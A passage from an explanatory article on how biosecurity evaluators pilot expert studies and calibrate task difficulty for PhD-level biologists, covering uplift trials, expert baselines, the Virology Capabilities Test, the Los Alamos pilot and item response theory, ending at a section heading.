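# Piloting and calibrating task difficulty for PhD-level participants in biosecurity evaluations

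## Why task difficulty decides what an expert study can show

Biosecurity evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) test whether an AI system could help someone cause biological harm. Evaluators can run many of these tests on the AI system alone, but for others they recruit trained biologists, usually with doctorates, to answer questions about virology, analyse data or write experimental plans. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and which safeguards to put on it. Those results depend heavily on how hard the tasks were for the participants. Evaluators therefore try the tasks on a few experts beforehand (piloting) and adjust the difficulty until the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard (calibration).

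PhD-level participants take part in two kinds of study. In a baseline study, qualified people attempt a task, and evaluators compare their score, called the expert baseline, with an AI system's score on the same task. This comparison helps evaluators judge whether the AI system could stand in for an expert. In an uplift trial, one group of participants, or arm, works with the AI system, while a control arm works without it, usually with internet access only. The trial estimates uplift, which is the change in human performance that access to the AI system causes.

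### The decisions that rest on these studies

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses human studies to judge its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview defines CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and to deploy them. CB-2, as defined in April 2026, is the ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

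Anthropic has since rewritten CB-2, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the change. Under the new wording, repeated in the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift and still fall short of the new threshold.

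Each study informs the assessment of either CB-1 or CB-2. For CB-1, Anthropic treats a model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, as notable once it reaches the experts' average of 0.221. It has also run a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote a virology protocol with and without AI help. For CB-2, it compares models with 57 people who attempted a biological design task set by Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. It also asked ten PhD-level biologists to construct threat scenarios with the model's help. Graders compared their work with results from earlier models, but the exercise was not a true uplift trial because it had no control group working without the model.

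Anthropic has conservatively treated several models as having CB-1 capabilities and has judged that none cross CB-2, though in June 2026 it called the CB-2 verdict on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi agreed that a later model did not cross CB-2 either, but asked how much higher the numbers would have had to be to change that verdict. Answering that requires knowing how hard the tasks were for the people attempting them.

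### Basic terms

An item is a question, task or line of a rubric (scoring guide) that is scored separately. A written plan graded against a checklist has as many items as the checklist has lines. An item's difficulty is how unlikely a participant of given ability is to succeed on it with the time, tools and reference material allowed. A participant's ability is their position on the same scale as difficulty.

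Placing people and items on one scale is the central idea of item response theory (IRT), a family of models that estimate ability and difficulty together from a table of who succeeded on what. The usual unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A 50% chance of success means odds of one to one, which is 0 logits. A 73% chance is about 1 logit and an 88% chance about 2. In the simplest IRT model, only the gap between the person and the item matters:

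probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In the simplest model, a participant whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and all items have the same discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates more able from less able participants. Real items differ in discrimination. If an item's wording is ambiguous or graders disagree about what counts as correct, a strong biologist may do little better on it than a weak one, so its discrimination is low whatever its difficulty.

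Headroom is the difference between the score participants reach without AI and the highest score the task can record. In a ceiling effect, there is too little headroom, so scores bunch near the maximum and the task can't measure further improvement. In a floor effect, scores bunch near the minimum and the task can't measure partial improvement. Plenty of headroom therefore doesn't guarantee that a task is useful, because headroom is largest when everyone fails.

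### The same benefit on four tasks

Suppose that every biologist in a trial has an ability of 0 logits, and that access to an AI system raises it to 1 logit. Evaluators run the trial four times, with ten people in each arm, and change only the difficulty of the task.

| Task difficulty (logits, invented) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in percentage points | Expected successes out of ten, without and with AI |
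|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | 9.8 and 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 | 3.8 and 6.2 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 | 0.5 and 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4 | 0.02 and 0.07 |

The AI system gives the same help in every row. An evaluator who chose the easiest or the hardest task would nonetheless report no uplift, and one who chose the task at 0.5 logits would report a large effect. (Even there, about four successes against six is a gap that chance alone often produces in groups of ten.)

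Ratios of success rates have the same problem as differences. Success rises about 1.6-fold on the task at 0.5 logits and 2.7-fold on the task at 6, so the largest ratio comes from the task that almost nobody completes. The odds ratio is the same in all four rows, about 2.7, which is one reason to work in logits. But an evaluator who sees no successes in either arm has almost no information for estimating it.

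Real AI help is less regular than this, and it also depends on the kind of task. Several of the experts who probed Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic concluded that it helps users most in the areas they know least about, although one cautioned that people may miss its errors outside their own field. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Laboratory work has produced much weaker evidence of uplift, and misjudged difficulty may be part of the reason. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the protocols in the Active Site trial of novices proved considerably harder than expert consultation and piloting had suggested.

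Expert baselines also depend on item difficulty. If the items are too easy, experts and AI systems both score near the maximum and nobody can tell which is better. If they are very hard, the experts' average is low and easy to exceed. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic recorded 0.483 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.574 for Claude Mythos Preview, both more than double the experts' 0.221. The test can still rank models, since none of these scores is near 1, but comparison with the average expert no longer distinguishes these two because both score higher.

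The Dyno task is more informative because its human scores cover a range. Anthropic set one threshold at the 75th percentile of the 57 participants and another at the best human performer. Claude Mythos Preview passed the lower threshold on both parts of the task, predicting what biological sequences do and designing new ones, and missed the higher threshold on both. Comparing the model only with the human average would not have shown where it falls within the range of human ability.

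### Why PhD-level participants are hard to calibrate for

People with doctorates lack the common starting point that novices share. Recruiters can define novices by what they have never done, and most novices start near the bottom of the scale. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) accordingly defines "real uplift" as raising a naïve actor to competent performance of a complex technical task.

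Specialty is the largest source of variation. A structural biologist, a bacterial geneticist and a plant pathologist may all hold PhDs, yet one may solve a cell-culture problem from memory while another finds it unfamiliar. They differ in several distinct abilities, and an average score hides this. Consider two hypothetical groups that each average 50% on the same item. In the first, every participant has an even chance of success. In the second, half are specialists 3 logits above the item's difficulty and half are outsiders 3 logits below it. If AI gives every participant a 1-logit benefit, the first group's average rises to 73%, but the second's rises only to 55%, because its specialists already succeeded nearly every time and its outsiders still usually fail. An evaluator who had checked only the original average would have judged the item well calibrated for both groups.

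The label "PhD-level" covers everyone from a new graduate to the head of a laboratory. Seniority does not reliably predict ability on a given item, since a laboratory head may know the field far better than a recent graduate but not have done bench work for years. Anthropic describes the participants in its trials as PhD-level biologists without bioweapons or defence expertise, which excludes some specialists but does not specify what the remaining biologists know. An earlier version of its policy referred more narrowly to "entry-level PhD biologists". A task designed for that group could be trivial for their supervisors.

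Experts are also scarce. Dyno has been collecting its 57 human results since 2018. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic's verdict but objected that the verdict relied heavily on human exercises with possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that, on a scale from 0 to 4, two of the three rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. With so few people, replacing one participant can change the conclusion. A pilot also leaves fewer experts for the main study, because someone who has already seen a task cannot attempt it afresh.

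The new wording of CB-2 makes differences between specialists and generalists matter more. To learn whether a model can substitute for a specialist, evaluators need a task that specialists can do and other biologists, without AI, mostly cannot. The task's difficulty must fall between the two groups' ability levels, and its discrimination must be high enough to separate them. Otherwise, a generalist using the model could match a specialist even if the model didn't help.

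An exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 came close to this design. Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group had five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using language models, develop a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The organisers concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But all five teams had the model, so the scores could be explained equally well if the task or the grading might not have separated specialists from generalists even without it. Seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model, which suggests that unaided teams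 would have scored near the bottom of the scale, but results from a few unaided teams would have been better evidence than participants' opinions.

### What difficulty is not

A task can be dangerous without being difficult, though evaluators easily mistake danger for difficulty. Danger depends on what someone could do with the task's result, while difficulty depends on who attempts the task and under what conditions. A hazardous procedure may include steps that any trained biologist finds routine, and most of a department may fail to solve a harmless puzzle. Evaluators can therefore replace a hazardous task with a proxy task, a harmless one that needs similar skills, but a perfectly safe proxy can still be far too easy.

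A task's length is also a poor guide to its difficulty. A single question on the Virology Capabilities Test is short, yet the average expert score is 0.221. Dyno's participants had two to three hours, and Anthropic's scenario writers had up to 16. Difficulty depends on how much time people have relative to what they need. In two later scenario exercises that thezvi quotes from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants in one and 14 of 16 in the other called the task impossible within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. If both judgements are sound, an unaided biologist could not do the task in two days but could do it in three weeks, so a difficulty figure is incomplete without its time limit.

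How hard a task is for people also does not show how hard it is for an AI system. Models score far above experts on the virology questions, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert on some DNA-design and laboratory-automation tasks. Models have been weaker than experts at open-ended planning. Anthropic reported that experts working with Claude Mythos Preview consistently reached largely feasible scenarios, while the model itself was poor at separating workable ideas from unworkable ones. The ranking of AI systems can also change from task to task. Mythos Preview did worse than two less capable predecessors on a test involving the screening of DNA orders.

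Comparisons between people and AI systems also require similar conditions, which are hard to arrange. For the Dyno task, the outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 compared researchers' wages with the price of the model's computing allowance. Their rough estimate was that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. If this is even approximately right, the people and the model faced the same problem at different levels of difficulty.

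### The order of work

Calibration starts with a pilot, in which a few experts attempt the draft tasks under the main study's time limits and tool restrictions. Evaluators first look for unclear instructions and faulty scoring, because no statistical method can recover the difficulty of a task that participants misread. They then estimate how hard each task is for the kinds of biologists they will recruit, and how uncertain that estimate is with so few responses.

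Evaluators need those estimates to set the headroom, which means choosing or altering tasks so that unaided participants score well below the maximum but not near the minimum. They match proxies last, because showing that a harmless task is about as hard as the hazardous one it represents requires some measure of difficulty for both. They often have to repeat these steps, since changing the time limit or substituting a proxy effectively gives participants a new task, which has to be piloted again.

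## Running a pilot with a handful of experts

A pilot with half a dozen experts will usually expose a badly written question, but six people are far too few to estimate what share of biologists could answer a given question.

The crudest faults should be gone before any expert sees the task, so someone on the team first completes it from start to finish with the materials that participants will receive. Before the trial of novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a technician did this with the supplied reagents. AI agents can also take a turn. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, nearly all of them randomised controlled trials (RCTs). An interviewee from an AI company proposed agents as extra pilot participants.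 They could cheaply reveal tasks that break easily or give credit for a shortcut, but they may not behave as people do, so Paskov and colleagues treat them as a supplement to a human pilot. (The research institute RAND had issued the interviews in March 2026 as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, in a series meant to invite informal peer review.)

### Recruiting and screening

Evaluators then define the reference population, the people for whom they want to measure the task's difficulty. The definition depends on the decision the study will inform. To learn whether a model can stand in for a scarce specialist, evaluators need both specialists and the biologists who would use the model instead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of AI assistance, recommends defining the population by expertise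 and familiarity with AI, and reporting how closely the participants match it.

Screening people with doctorates requires a more specific measure of expertise than their degree subject. A useful screening form covers which techniques a person has carried out, how often and how recently, and includes a few harmless questions about those techniques to check the answers. The same guidelines call for both self-reported and objectively measured competence, collected before participants learn which arm they are in. A pilot with six experts cannot establish whether the screening predicts performance, but it can show whether experts understand the form.

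It is difficult to find people for the pilot without using up the main study's experts. Evaluators often turn to their own colleagues or to people who already hold a security clearance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, warns that such groups may be unrepresentative. Staff of AI companies may be more technically skilled than many threat actors, and people with clearances may know the subject better. Colleagues also tend to share the question writer's unwritten assumptions, so in a pilot they may read an ambiguous question as its author intended. Cost can also lead researchers to use less representative participants. One of Paskov's interviewees studied AI use in legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive, and a biosecurity team that pilots on graduate students makes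 a similar compromise.

### Time, tools and pay

Time limits are the hardest to set of the conditions that a pilot shares with the main study. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which three experts try a test, the evaluators use that trial to set an eight-hour limit, and none of the three joins the baseline study. Keeping them out of the baseline is good practice, but three people are too few to set a limit. If evaluators use the slowest pilot participant's time, on average a quarter of later participants will need longer, because a newcomer is as likely as any of the three to be the slowest of the four. With six pilot participants, an average of one in seven will need longer. Both figures assume that everyone in the pilot finished.

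It is hard to keep AI out of the control arm because search engines now build it into their results and participants can consult a chatbot at home after a session. Suppose 38% of people succeed on an item without AI and 62% with it. If 30% of control participants secretly use a model, the control arm's success rate rises to 45% and the measured uplift falls from 24 percentage points to 17. In a pilot, the same behaviour makes the item look easier than it is without AI.

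Paskov's interviewees had several remedies. Some evaluators hand out restricted laptops or block websites on the network, and some schedule the two arms at different times so that participants cannot swap tips. Others let participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they used AI, so that the evaluators can exclude their data. A pilot is an easy way to find out whether the blocks work and whether participants understand the rule, since some will believe that reading an AI-written summary at the top of a search page does not count as using AI.

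Pay affects participants' effort and honesty. McCaslin and colleagues recommend an hourly rate that matches participants' skills, with bonuses for reaching milestones, because experts who don't try hard set the baseline too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is. Paskov and colleagues point out that bonuses also give control participants a reason to cheat. Evaluators who plan to pay bonuses in the main study should therefore pay them in the pilot too, or they will misjudge both problems.

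Some of the pilot participants should work with the AI system, in an interface that otherwise matches the control arm's. Evaluators often provide training because people differ widely in how well they use these tools. The training may also teach some biology, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to both arms rather than only the AI arm. Results from the AI arm can also go out of date. An interviewee who was designing a cybersecurity study noticed that the same public model had begun to refuse far more requests. Unless the developer can guarantee a fixed version, evaluators need to check the AI arm again shortly before the main study.

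### The session and the interview

Each expert attempts the task while saying aloud what they are doing and why. The evaluator keeps quiet, apart from reminding the participant to keep talking, and writes down any hint or clarification they give, since help changes the difficulty. Because talking slows people down, evaluators who want realistic timings let some participants work in silence and review the screen recording with them afterwards.

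The recording helps the evaluator distinguish a misread question from a gap in knowledge, since both look the same on a score sheet. In the interview, the evaluator asks the expert to restate the question in their own words, say how confident they were in each answer, and name anything they had to guess.

| Defect | How it shows in a pilot | What evaluators do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | Participants restate the question in different ways | Reword it and try it on new people |
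| Wrong or incomplete answer key | A specialist gives a "wrong" answer and can defend it | Ask independent experts to check the key, then rescore |
| Missing information | Several people ask for the same fact, or assume different values for it | Supply the fact or state the assumption |
| Unrealistic time limit | People are still making steady progress at the end, or finish long before it | Change the limit or the length of the task |
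| Hidden AI use in the control arm | Recordings show AI-written search results, or participants cannot explain their own text | Block the tools and restate the rule |

A wrong answer key does the most damage because the people who know most lose marks for correct answers. If specialists score below generalists, evaluators should recheck the key immediately. The usual safeguard is to have other experts review the questions and to discard those on which they disagree. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to explain how they handled such cases. This explanation is important because a disputed question may be faulty, but it may also be hard or concern something the field has not settled. Evaluators who discard every disputed question can end up with a noticeably easier test.

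Experts, unlike most novices, know several ways to reach the same result, which creates another difficulty. McCaslin and colleagues note that a laboratory study may be able to supply equipment for only one technique. A written task has the equivalent problem if its scoring guide covers only the author's preferred method. When a pilot participant takes an unexpected but sound route, evaluators must either credit it or revise the task to clearly exclude it.

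After revising the task, the evaluators pilot it again on people who have not seen it. They should not pool scores from the old and new versions. They repeat this until a round produces no serious new faults, then freeze the tasks and scoring rules. Changing the scoring rules during the main study would make its early and late results incomparable.

### Finding faults and measuring difficulty

Suppose that a flaw in an item trips up 30% of the reference population. Each participant has a 70% chance of escaping it, so the chance that all six escape is 0.7 multiplied by itself six times, or about 12%. The flaw therefore appears at least once with a probability of 88%. In general:

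chance of seeing a flaw = 1 − (1 − share of people affected)^(number of participants)

Hearing one expert misread a sentence is often enough for an evaluator to see what is wrong with it. The evaluator does not need to know how many others would misread it.

Difficulty is estimated from the proportion of participants who succeed, and six attempts barely constrain that proportion. If three of six experts succeed, the obvious estimate is 50%, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 12% to 88%. The lower end is the success rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. In logits, the item could be anywhere from 2 logits harder than the participants' ability to 2 logits easier. If nobody succeeds, the upper end is the value of p for which (1 − p)^6 = 0.025, which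 is 46%, so nearly half of the population could still be able to do an item that all six experts failed.

| Participants | Chance of seeing a flaw that affects 30% of people | Chance of seeing a flaw that affects 10% | 95% interval if half succeed | Upper limit if nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 34% | 7% to 93% | 60% |
| 6 | 88% | 47% | 12% to 88% | 46% |
| 12 | 99% | 72% | 21% to 79% | 26% |
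| 24 | over 99.9% | 92% | 29% to 71% | 14% |

Even with 24 experts, more than many biosecurity teams could recruit for a pilot, the interval is about 40 percentage points wide. Item response theory extracts somewhat more information from the same responses by analysing all the items together, but it cannot make up for having so few people.

The calculation assumes that participants are drawn at random from the reference population, which is seldom true in a pilot. If the population is half specialists and half generalists, a sentence that misleads 60% of the generalists and none of the specialists affects 30% of people overall, yet a pilot with six specialists will never reveal the flaw. A pilot with three specialists and three generalists has a 94% chance of revealing it, slightly better than one with six people picked at random. With so few places, evaluators do better to choose a mix of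 backgrounds than to take whoever replies first.

Published rules for the size of a pilot serve different purposes, and evaluators can easily borrow the wrong one. The best known is 12 people per group, from Steven Julious's *Sample size of 12 per group rule of thumb for a pilot study* (2005). He meant it for clinical trials with no earlier data to plan from and with outcomes measured on a continuous scale. He chose 12 partly because extra participants soon stop adding much precision. With six people in a group, the 95% confidence interval for an average extends about 1.05 standard deviations either side of it, compared with 0.64 for 12 people and 0.42 for 24. Twelve is thus a sensible compromise for estimating an average and getting a rough idea of how much people vary before choosing the size of the main trial. It is much less useful for a pass-or-fail task, where six successes in 12 leave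 an interval from 21% to 79%.

*A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies* (Viechtbauer et al., 2015) gives the number of participants a pilot needs for a chosen chance of seeing a problem of a given frequency. A 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects 5% of people requires 59 participants, while a problem that affects 30% requires nine. This is the more suitable rule for an expert pilot, and it also shows that a small pilot is likely to miss rare problems.

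For full uplift trials, the Los Alamos team proposes that the AI group be about as large as the inverse of the probability that a threat actor would give up on the AI system after a recent failure. A very persistent actor with a 1% chance of giving up would call for at least 100 participants, because the team reasons that the trial should detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. Even with 100 participants, however, a trial would have a 37% chance of never observing an event that occurs 1% of the time.

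### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the expert average that Anthropic uses as a reference point, shows what review and baseline testing can achieve on a larger scale. In *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)*, Götting and colleagues (2025) assembled 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, contributed by dozens of virologists with doctorates. The questions cover basic knowledge, image interpretation and tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down). Other virologists reviewed the drafts. This can catch ambiguous wording and wrong answers, but agreeing that an answer is correct is much easier than producing it, so the team needed experts to attempt the questions to learn how hard they were.

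Those experts, who could use the internet, averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own areas of virology. OpenAI's o3, then the best-performing model, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties.

The specialists' low average of 22.1% is partly due to the question format. Each question presents several statements, and a participant earns credit only by selecting every correct one and no others, so an expert who is often nearly right can still score badly. On a question with six statements, for example, an expert who judged each one correctly 78% of the time would get the whole question right a little over 22% of the time, if the judgements were independent. Faulty questions could also produce a low average, so evaluators who see this result in a small pilot should still recheck the answer key.

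Tailoring makes the average harder to interpret. The experts answered questions only in their own areas, so their average is presumably higher than a typical virologist would score on the whole test. A model answers every question, so when Anthropic compares a model's score with 0.221, it is comparing one system's performance across virology with that of many people, each working where they were strongest. The comparison favours the humans, which makes exceeding the average a more demanding standard than outscoring a typical virologist on the whole test.

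The mix of specialties also affects the average. Suppose experts succeed on 30% of the questions in a common specialty and 10% of those in a rare one, and the test has equal numbers of both. If responses were split evenly between the specialties, the baseline would be 20%. If three-quarters came from the common specialty, it would be 25%, though neither the experts nor the questions had changed. A fair comparison has to score the model on the same questions with the same weights. Comparing o3 with each expert on that expert's own questions does this.

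For calibration, the greatest limitation of matching questions to each expert's field is that it hides the difference between specialists and everyone else. Evaluators learn how hard a question is for people who work on its subject, but not for the generalists whom AI might enable to do a specialist's work. Experts also answer different questions, so a low score may reflect a weak expert or a hard set of questions, and evaluators can tell which only if some questions go to several groups. They could keep the benefits of tailoring by giving each expert mostly questions from their own field and a few shared ones from outside it.

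### The Los Alamos pilot

The Los Alamos pilot covered everything from recruitment to laboratory confirmation of the result. Its ten participants were Los Alamos staff who had never worked in a wet laboratory. The team randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1. All ten received the same instructions and supplies for a common, harmless three-day task: getting bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and produce a protein from it. They worked separately, under observation, and could make two attempts. An expert offered brief help to anyone who got stuck.

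| | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The results favor the AI arm but give little information about the size of any benefit. If AI had no effect on who finished on the first attempt, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the first row about half the time.

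The pilot was much better at finding faults. Volunteers in an early version used a speech and video version of ChatGPT, because the team expected novices to prefer it to text. The volunteers found it distracting, and it often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The team switched to o1, which seemed to solve both problems, although participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down. The daily records also showed where the difficulty lay, since five of the six failures on the first attempt happened on the second day. Two of the seven people who passed every daily check had no detectable protein at the end, so evaluators who relied on those checks would have counted two failures as successes.

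The team also concluded that the task had low resolving power, meaning too little headroom. The evidence for this claim about difficulty is weak. Three successes in five attempts give an exact 95% confidence interval of 15% to 95% for the success rate. The successes also came with expert help, so the team cautions against taking the result as ground truth. The pilot gave good reason to doubt that the task was hard enough, but it could not show that the task was easy.

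Several of the lessons also apply to participants with doctorates. Evaluators should decide beforehand when observers may help and record each time they do, since experts ask for clarification too. They should prefer measured results to observers' impressions. The team also recommends dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one. This matters even more with experts, because a specialist who stops after failing the first segment provides only one piece of information for a day's pay. Evaluators can learn more from the same person by supplying a correct intermediate result so that they can continue.

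The team found it too expensive to search for an ideal protocol. If a task is too easy, it suggests keeping a realistic protocol and adding obstacles, such as less time, incomplete reagents or mislabelled samples. This approach suits experts less well. A mislabelled sample may well defeat an experienced biologist, but it would mostly test whether they suspect the organisers of a trick. A shorter time limit is easier to defend if the people in the threat scenario would also be short of time.

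Paskov's interviewees also had concerns about task choice. Six of the 16 studies they discussed concerned biology, and the median study had 110 participants, so the problems were not limited to very small studies. To keep a study manageable, evaluators usually test only one of the many routes by which someone might cause harm. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on the others. The interviewees' suggestions included scoring the parts of a task separately and building shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost of piloting among organisations. They also suggested asking subject experts and the people who will use the results, before the study starts, how well the task represents the real problem and what each possible result would imply. A pilot can easily include this last step, since the experts are already present and have just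 done the task.

The Los Alamos team doubts that formal hypothesis tests make sense for uplift studies at all, given how much people vary. It would rather collect detailed descriptions of how participants use the AI system. The 33 guidelines for AI trials, by contrast, set a threshold of p below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, which is stricter than most fields use. The Los Alamos approach is right for a pilot. It is harder to accept for a main trial on which a developer will base a release decision, because detailed descriptions of ten people don't show whether the next ten would behave the same way.

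### Reporting the pilot

Readers of model cards often cannot tell what participants did. One of Paskov's interviewees complained of not knowing whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise. The STREAM standard addresses this with two levels of disclosure. To meet the minimum, a report on a human baseline gives the number of participants, their specific fields and qualifications, a summary of their scores, the time allowed and the resources available. To earn full credit, it also explains how the evaluators recruited and motivated people, how long a typical question took and how uncertain the scores are.

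McCaslin and colleagues also expect developers to disclose any important difference between the test people took and the one the model took. Their examples include grading people only on questions that match their expertise, as happened in the Virology Capabilities Test. The developer's own report has to include this information even if someone else ran the baseline study and published it elsewhere. A developer that quotes the 22.1% figure should therefore also say that the questions were matched to each expert.

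STREAM's main criteria apply to tests of AI systems on their own, but its Appendix B offers preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Several interviewees said that piloting and revising a task before recruiting many participants helps catch problems early. The appendix recommends reporting how evaluators chose and designed the task, why they chose their measures, whether they consulted subject experts at the relevant points, and what they did to prevent cheating and contact between participants.

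*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends (Guideline 27) that evaluators pilot the full protocol on people who will not take part in the main study, check that graders agree with one another, look for ceiling and floor effects, and test the technical set-up. It also recommends that they report all the pilot's findings and every change they made as a result. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its 33 guidelines produces better studies, but this one takes little effort to follow.

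A good pilot report keeps each round and each version of an item separate. It lists the participants' specialties, the conditions they worked under, the help they received and how many of them encountered each fault. It gives results as counts, such as "three of six", instead of percentages, so that readers can see how small the sample was. It also states which items the evaluators dropped because they seemed too hard or too easy. Suppose that a draft test contains 50 items, each of which 30% of experts can do. In a pilot with six experts, about six of those items will have no successes purely by chance. If the evaluators discard these items as impossible, they will lose good items. If they keep only these items to make the test hard, they will find in the main study that the items are easier than they seemed.

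Some of this information may be unsafe to publish. A list of where experts failed on a hazardous task could help someone carry it out. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

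## Estimating item difficulty from few expert responses

After removing faulty items, evaluators have a table showing which experts succeeded on which items. The table is usually small and often has gaps, because experts mainly answer items in their own fields. To estimate difficulty from it, evaluators need a model of how an expert's ability and an item's difficulty together affect success. With so few experts, the choice of model and estimation method can greatly change the estimates.

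### Proportion correct and item-total correlation

The simplest measure of difficulty is the proportion of experts who succeed. In this invented example, ten experts each attempted the same three items.

| Number of experts | Item A | Item B | Item C | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | 3 |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | 2 |
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Right | 2 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 1 |
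| 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1 |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| **Successes out of ten** | 8 | 5 | 2 | |

Item A looks easiest, with 80% correct, and item C hardest, with 20%. The same people attempted all three items, so the comparison is at least fair.

Evaluators usually report proportion correct alongside the item-total correlation, which is the correlation between success on one item and the total score. It is a rough guide to discrimination, but the total includes the item itself, which inflates the correlation. Item B has an item-total correlation of 0.62, yet the five experts who solved it and the five who failed it both averaged one success on the other two items, so its correlation with the rest of the test is zero. Evaluators should therefore leave the item out of the total, particularly when a test is short.

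Ten experts are too few for even the corrected correlation to be reliable. If an item has no true relationship with the rest of the test, the correlation will fall between about −0.63 and 0.63 in 95% of samples of ten. A strongly negative value deserves attention because it means weaker experts did better on the item than stronger ones. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, note that a well-filtered set of problems should not contain such items. When one appears in an expert test, the answer key is the first thing to check.

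Proportion correct is misleading when different experts answer different items. Suppose ten virologists attempt item X, ten general microbiologists attempt item Y, and five people in each group succeed. Both items have a proportion correct of 50%, but if the virologists are much more able, X is much harder than Y. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to ranking test questions by how often AI models fail them. A difficulty estimate should depend on how many respondents failed the item and how capable they were.

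### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

Researchers call the simplest IRT model the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and usually write it in symbols:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability of success, θ (theta) is the expert's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects P, so evaluators can set the zero of the scale anywhere. They often set it at the average difficulty of the items.

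The model makes it possible to compare two items without knowing how able anyone is. Take an expert who solved exactly one of items A and B. The odds that it was A rather than B are

exp(θ − b_A) / exp(θ − b_B) = exp(b_B − b_A)

The expert's ability cancels out. In the invented table, five experts solved exactly one of A and B, and four of them solved A. The odds are four to one, so B is harder than A by ln 4, or 1.39 logits. The counts for B and C are also four to one, which gives another 1.39 logits. The counts for A and C are six to none, which give no finite estimate on their own.

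Conditional maximum likelihood combines all these comparisons by finding the difficulties that make the observed pattern of successes most probable, given each expert's total score. For this table the estimates are −1.51 for A, 0 for B and 1.51 for C. An expert who solved two of the three items has an estimated ability of 0.94 and thus about a 36% chance of solving an item as hard as C. The expert who solved everything and the expert who solved nothing provide no information about which items are harder, so the difficulty estimates come from only eight experts.

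The approximate 95% interval for the difficulty gap between B and C runs from −0.8 to 3.8 logits, so C could be slightly easier than B even though five experts solved B and only two solved C. The interval for the gap between A and C runs from 0.3 to 5.7 logits, so these ten experts' responses establish that C is harder than A, but not by how much.

The two-parameter model adds discrimination, a:

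P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When the discrimination, a, is 1, this is the Rasch model. An expert whose ability is 1 logit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of success when a is 1, an 88% chance when it is 2, and a 62% chance when it is 0.5. The estimate of difficulty also depends on a. Suppose that 27% of experts with an ability of 0 solve an item. Its difficulty is 1 logit if a is 1, 0.5 if a is 2, and 2 if a is 0.5. An evaluator who uses the wrong value of a will therefore get the wrong difficulty, unless the experts succeed about half the time.

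### Why joint maximum likelihood is inconsistent

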